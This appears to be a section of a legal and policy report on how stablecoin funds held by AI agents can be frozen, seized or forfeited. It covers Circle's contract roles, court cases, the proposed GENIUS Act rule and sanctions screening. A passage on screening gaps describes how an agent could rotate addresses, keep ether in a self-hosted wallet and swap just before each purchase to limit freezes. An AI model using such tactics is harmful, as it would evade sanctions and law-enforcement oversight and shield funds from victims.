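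The FATF's requirements apply to a "natural or legal person" that exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto-assets for others as a business. Software doing this work wouldn't meet the definition by itself. For decentralised finance, under the 2021 guidance, countries should look for a creator, owner or operator who keeps control or sufficient influence over the service, even if the service calls itself decentralised. This would cover most people who run agents today, but not a developer who had truly given up control.

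## How funds held by an agent can be frozen or seized

An agent that holds USDC depends on Circle, the issuer, even if it never goes through an identity check. Circle can block any address, and the private key then can't move the USDC there. A private key therefore gives its holder only conditional control over a stablecoin, whoever owns the money.

### What Circle can do to a balance

The USDC contract gives special powers to certain addresses, all of which Circle controls. Circle calls these powers roles.

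| Role | Power | Effect on an agent with 50 USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklister | Adds an address to the block list or removes it | The agent can neither send nor receive USDC |
| Pauser | Stops all transfers, for example after a serious bug | Nobody can pay anybody in USDC |
| Minter | Creates tokens up to an allowance, and destroys tokens that it owns itself | None, because a minter can't destroy the agent's tokens |
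| Admin | Replaces the contract's code | Depends on the new code |

A blocked agent can still sign an x402 payment, but the stablecoin contract rejects the transfer when someone submits it. The contract also rejects payments the agent signed before the block, which revoking its wallet access would not stop. Facilitators simulate each transfer before approving it, so they should detect the block before the seller does any work. The agent can still move ether held at the same address.

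Under its published policy, Circle blocks an address only when the security of the USDC network is at risk or when a law or a legal order from an authority with jurisdiction requires it. It may lift the block once the authority confirms that the order no longer applies or the security incident is over. The policy describes no way for the holder to appeal to Circle.

Circle can't block individual tokens, so it has to block everything at an address, even if the address is a smart contract that pools money from many users. If Circle blocked the escrow contract that x402 uses for batch settlement, every agent with a deposit there would lose access to its deposit. Circle reserves the right to object to an order to block an address with pooled funds, but only if it decides that the block would threaten the stablecoin.

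### Whether Circle can take the tokens back

A fraud case in Wisconsin involved the limit in the table's third row. A scammer had persuaded a man to convert part of his savings into USDC. In August 2025 a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 of the stolen tokens, and Circle did so. In December a judge ordered it to invalidate them and issue the same amount to the sheriff. Circle said it could not do this, and in April 2026 prosecutors charged it with contempt of court, according to Unchained's *Circle fights to dismiss Wisconsin contempt case over frozen USDC*. On 30 June Circle asked the court to dismiss the case, also arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

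Tether, which issues USDT, can destroy tokens in a suspect's wallet and issue new ones to the police. It told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that it had reissued $1.1 billion this way. A tracing specialist argues in ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* that Circle could update its code to do the same. Circle is right that its present contract doesn't allow this, but the admin role lets Circle change the contract.

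Circle has found a way to hand over the value of frozen USDC without new code, by creating an equal amount of new USDC. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and Circle blocked addresses holding stolen USDC the same day. In November the US Justice Department sued for about $1.17 billion of the stolen USDC, held at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. The Turkish news article *Binance saldırısında Circle devreye girdi* reported that Circle agreed to create the same amount for the government if the court orders forfeiture. The court had not ordered it as of late November, according to *Circle Aktie* (2026), a German article on Circle's shares.

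Replacing stolen tokens with new ones works only if the block on the old tokens is permanent. Suppose $100 in reserve backs 100 stolen tokens, and Circle blocks them and issues 100 new ones. The ledger now shows 200 tokens, but holders can redeem only the new 100, so the reserve is still large enough. If Circle later lifted the block, it would owe $200 and have $100.

Some newer token designs have seizure built in. Base documents a function that moves a holder's balance to another address in a single operation, and Tempo lets an issuer destroy tokens at blocked addresses. An agent paid in such a token could lose its balance without signing anything.

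### The proposed rule of 10 April 2026

The GENIUS Act lets a company issue payment stablecoins only if it is able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn them, or to prevent their transfer, and does carry them out. Details are in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, administers US sanctions. Under the proposal, an issuer would have two separate duties:

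- It must be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law.
- It must be able to comply with any lawful order, and must comply.

Both duties extend to transfers between third parties that involve the issuer only through its smart contract. An agent paying from a self-hosted wallet would not be Circle's customer under the June proposal on identification, but Circle would still have to be able to stop the agent's payments. FinCEN reasons that issuers deal directly with a small number of mostly institutional customers, while most illicit activity takes place among other users.

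An order has to specify the coins or the account with "reasonable particularity", but it doesn't need to name a person. FinCEN counts a blockchain address as an account for such orders, though not for identity checks.

The issuer wouldn't have to judge for itself whether a transfer was illegal or report suspicious transfers between third parties. FinCEN expects that requiring such reports would force issuers to monitor transfers worldwide and file reports containing very little information. Sanctions rules are stricter, because OFAC can fine a US issuer for letting a sanctioned person use its smart contract even if the issuer had no reason to know. This gives issuers a motive to monitor transfers anyway.

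The proposal would make it harder for Circle to repeat the answer it gave in Wisconsin. FinCEN writes that federal courts regularly order issuers to burn tokens and reissue them to a government wallet, and that issuers would have to be able to comply. But it understands "burn" to mean permanently removing tokens from circulation by any method, so blocking the old tokens forever and creating new ones might be enough to comply. A state warrant may also fall outside the duty to obey lawful orders, because the Act's definition, quoted in Sammis Law Firm's *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, covers orders issued "under Federal law".

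The rule does not appear to be final, since Mayer Brown still listed it as a proposal on 5 November. The stablecoin rules that went to the White House later that month cover money laundering, so a final version may be close. FinCEN and OFAC proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after they issue it (Mayer Brown, April 2026). The Act itself, not the rule, imposes the basic duty to obey lawful orders.

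### Suing the money

A freeze stops the money from moving but doesn't change who owns it. To become the owner, the US government can use civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property instead of a person. In Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem*, from a case in Missouri, the only defendant is "approximately 1,201,127.55191 USDT". A case usually runs like this:

1. The government secures the tokens, through a freeze or by having them moved to its own wallet.
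2. It files a complaint that connects them to a crime, for example as the proceeds of wire fraud or as property involved in money laundering.
3. It notifies anyone it knows to have a possible interest and publishes a notice for everyone else.
4. People who say the tokens are theirs file claims under penalty of perjury.
5. If there is a valid claim, the government has to prove that the connection to the crime is more likely than not. A claimant can still win by proving that they are an innocent owner.
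6. If nobody files a claim, the government asks for a default judgment.

A missing owner therefore makes forfeiture easier for the government. In November 2024, the government sued for more than $5.5 million in stablecoins that it linked to drug trafficking, and in February 2026 the court ordered forfeiture by default. An agent can't file a claim because it isn't a legal person. Its developer can, but would have to swear to an interest in the money, which is awkward after years of describing the agent as ownerless. *Van Loon* offers little defense against forfeiture because the government is suing the tokens rather than an unowned smart contract.

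The government still needs a crime. An agent that has earned its USDC honestly doesn't become liable to forfeiture because nobody owns it.

*United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, filed in Washington on 18 June 2025, is a large-scale example of this method. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $225M in Funds* links the tokens to fake investment schemes whose operators first win the victim's trust. The government alleges that a network of addresses made hundreds of thousands of transfers to hide where the money came from and who controlled it. It didn't need to establish who owned each address before suing. The victims included a small Kansas bank that failed after its chief executive became involved in such a scheme, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT* (2025). The case appears to be pending,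 since Law360's page lists no ruling and FinCEN and OFAC still described the claims as allegations in April 2026.

Claimants to seized funds can be victims, the deployer, a business partner with a share in the money, or creditors with no connection to the crime. In a 2024 case, the Department of Justice (2024) named two potential claimants to almost $5 million in tokens. In a much larger case, over 127,271 bitcoin, people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 are seeking the coins to collect damages from Iran. In March 2026, a federal judge allowed them to pursue the coins, as Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025) reports. Prosecutors say the coins have only a very weak connection to Iran.

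Courts in different countries can also assert authority over the same funds. An Abu Dhabi court froze assets from the Binance theft at the request of the company that operates Binance's wallets, and about $825 million in USDC is now subject to both that order and the US lawsuit. US orders prevail if they conflict with the Abu Dhabi court's, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. The Abu Dhabi court hasn't decided who owns the tokens.

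An agent's wallet would rarely hold enough money to justify a forfeiture lawsuit. According to Sammis Law Firm, a federal agency can begin an administrative forfeiture of cryptocurrency worth less than $500,000 by publishing a notice on a government website. No judge needs to be involved unless somebody files a claim, which an agent couldn't do even if it read the notice.

### What screening can miss

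Wallet providers try to stop forbidden payments before they settle. Circle screens every transfer from an Agent Wallet against "sanctions controls" before submitting it, and blocks those that involve sanctioned entities. Coinbase does much the same for its Agentic Wallets. x402's standard verification steps don't include sanctions screening, so facilitators that want to screen payers have to add it themselves. American facilitators have a good reason to do so, because OFAC's rules apply to every US company.

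The simplest check compares an address with a list of known bad addresses, so it misses new ones. US prosecutors allege that the operators of Garantex, a sanctioned exchange, moved its stablecoins to a new wallet every day to evade blockchain analysis. An agent could move its funds to a new address for every purchase, since creating addresses is free.

Analysts can also trace where an address got its money. If a sanctioned group sends 50 USDC to a new address, the ledger shows the link. But if the group's agent earns the 50 USDC by selling reports to other agents, the money has an innocent history. The only problem is who gives the agent its orders, which the ledger doesn't record.

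Sanctions law also depends on facts that a blockchain address doesn't reveal. A company is subject to blocking if sanctioned people own at least half of it, even if the company is not on a sanctions list. US issuers generally may not let people in Iran use their contracts, but an address doesn't show which country its user is in. A provider that sees its user's internet connection might be able to guess the country from it, while a facilitator that receives payments through a seller's server may see much less.

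### Bitcoin and ether

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can block an address the way a stablecoin issuer can. The Abu Dhabi court file on the Binance theft lists $2.5 billion in USDT, $1.42 billion in bitcoin and $826 million in USDC, according to the German article *Stablecoins* (2026). Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in USDT after the theft. By contrast, 18,270 stolen bitcoin, worth about $1.1 billion at late-November prices, had stayed in place only because the thieves had not moved them. The thieves had already put at least $247 million through bitcoin transactions that mix many people's coins to hide their origin.

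To seize bitcoin, the government needs the private key or the cooperation of someone who has it. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* reports that, in the case of the 127,271 bitcoin, the government says the accused man personally kept the wallets' keys. If an agent's key existed only inside sealed hardware, officials could take the machine and still not get the key. They wouldn't need the key to seize USDC, because Circle could block the old tokens and issue new ones. A sealed key therefore protects an agent's ether from seizure far better than its USDC.

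Other firms still have some control. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) notes that exchanges can restrict trading and withdrawals and that custodians can limit access to assets. Sellers can refuse payments from an address they distrust. But an agent that keeps ether in a self-hosted wallet doesn't have to use an exchange. It could swap a few dollars into USDC through a trading contract just before each purchase, so a freeze would affect very little of its money. It would still bear the risk that ether falls in price.

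### Freezing too late and freezing the wrong holder

If an untraceable agent cheats someone, the money at the agent's address may be all the victim can recover, and only a freeze can keep it there. Circle freezes tokens only when "legally compelled", a policy it says protects users from arbitrary or political interference. Law enforcement officials complain that it acts too slowly. Getting a court order takes much longer than a stablecoin transfer, which takes seconds. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the order came too late. Tether grants some requests without a court order and says it has helped freeze about $4.7 billion.

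New York prosecutors see a financial motive, because Circle keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. In July 2026, before the Binance theft, Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen, according to a researcher cited by ICIJ. At 4% interest, the reserves behind those tokens would earn nearly $4.8 million a year. That is small for a company that ICIJ valued at $17 billion, and the legal reasons for caution were probably more important. The reserves behind the roughly $1.17 billion that Circle blocked after the theft would earn almost $47 million a year at the same rate. This makes the motive stronger, but Circle has agreed to replace those tokens if the court orders forfeiture.

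On 23 March 2026, Circle blocked 16 addresses under a sealed order in a US civil case. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that the owners included casinos, currency brokers and payment processors, that none of them were under sanctions, and that they had no warning. It also reports that one address belonged to a smart contract connecting Ethereum to another blockchain, so the block affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. By 28 March, Circle had reportedly unblocked five of the 16 addresses (Basu, 2026, *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*).

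Circle followed its policy in that case and a court issued the order, so requiring a court order evidently doesn't guarantee the holder a hearing first. Advance notice would defeat the purpose of a freeze, because anyone who expected one would move the money. A short freeze that lapses unless a judge extends it would protect holders better. In the Binance case, the first restraint lasted 14 days, and Circle and Binance both agreed to extend it.

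A quick hearing is less useful to an owner whose agent holds only 50 USDC, since an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than that. It is no use to an agent without an owner, because nobody can appear on the agent's behalf.

Sellers that accept payments from agents can also lose access to their funds. Suppose an honest seller has $5,000 at its payment address and unknowingly accepts $50 that an agent's hijacker stole. Under the property rules for tokens, the seller can probably keep the $50. But if an investigator traces the theft to that address and obtains an order against it, Circle has to block the whole balance, and the seller can't use any of the $5,050 until a court or the investigator releases it.
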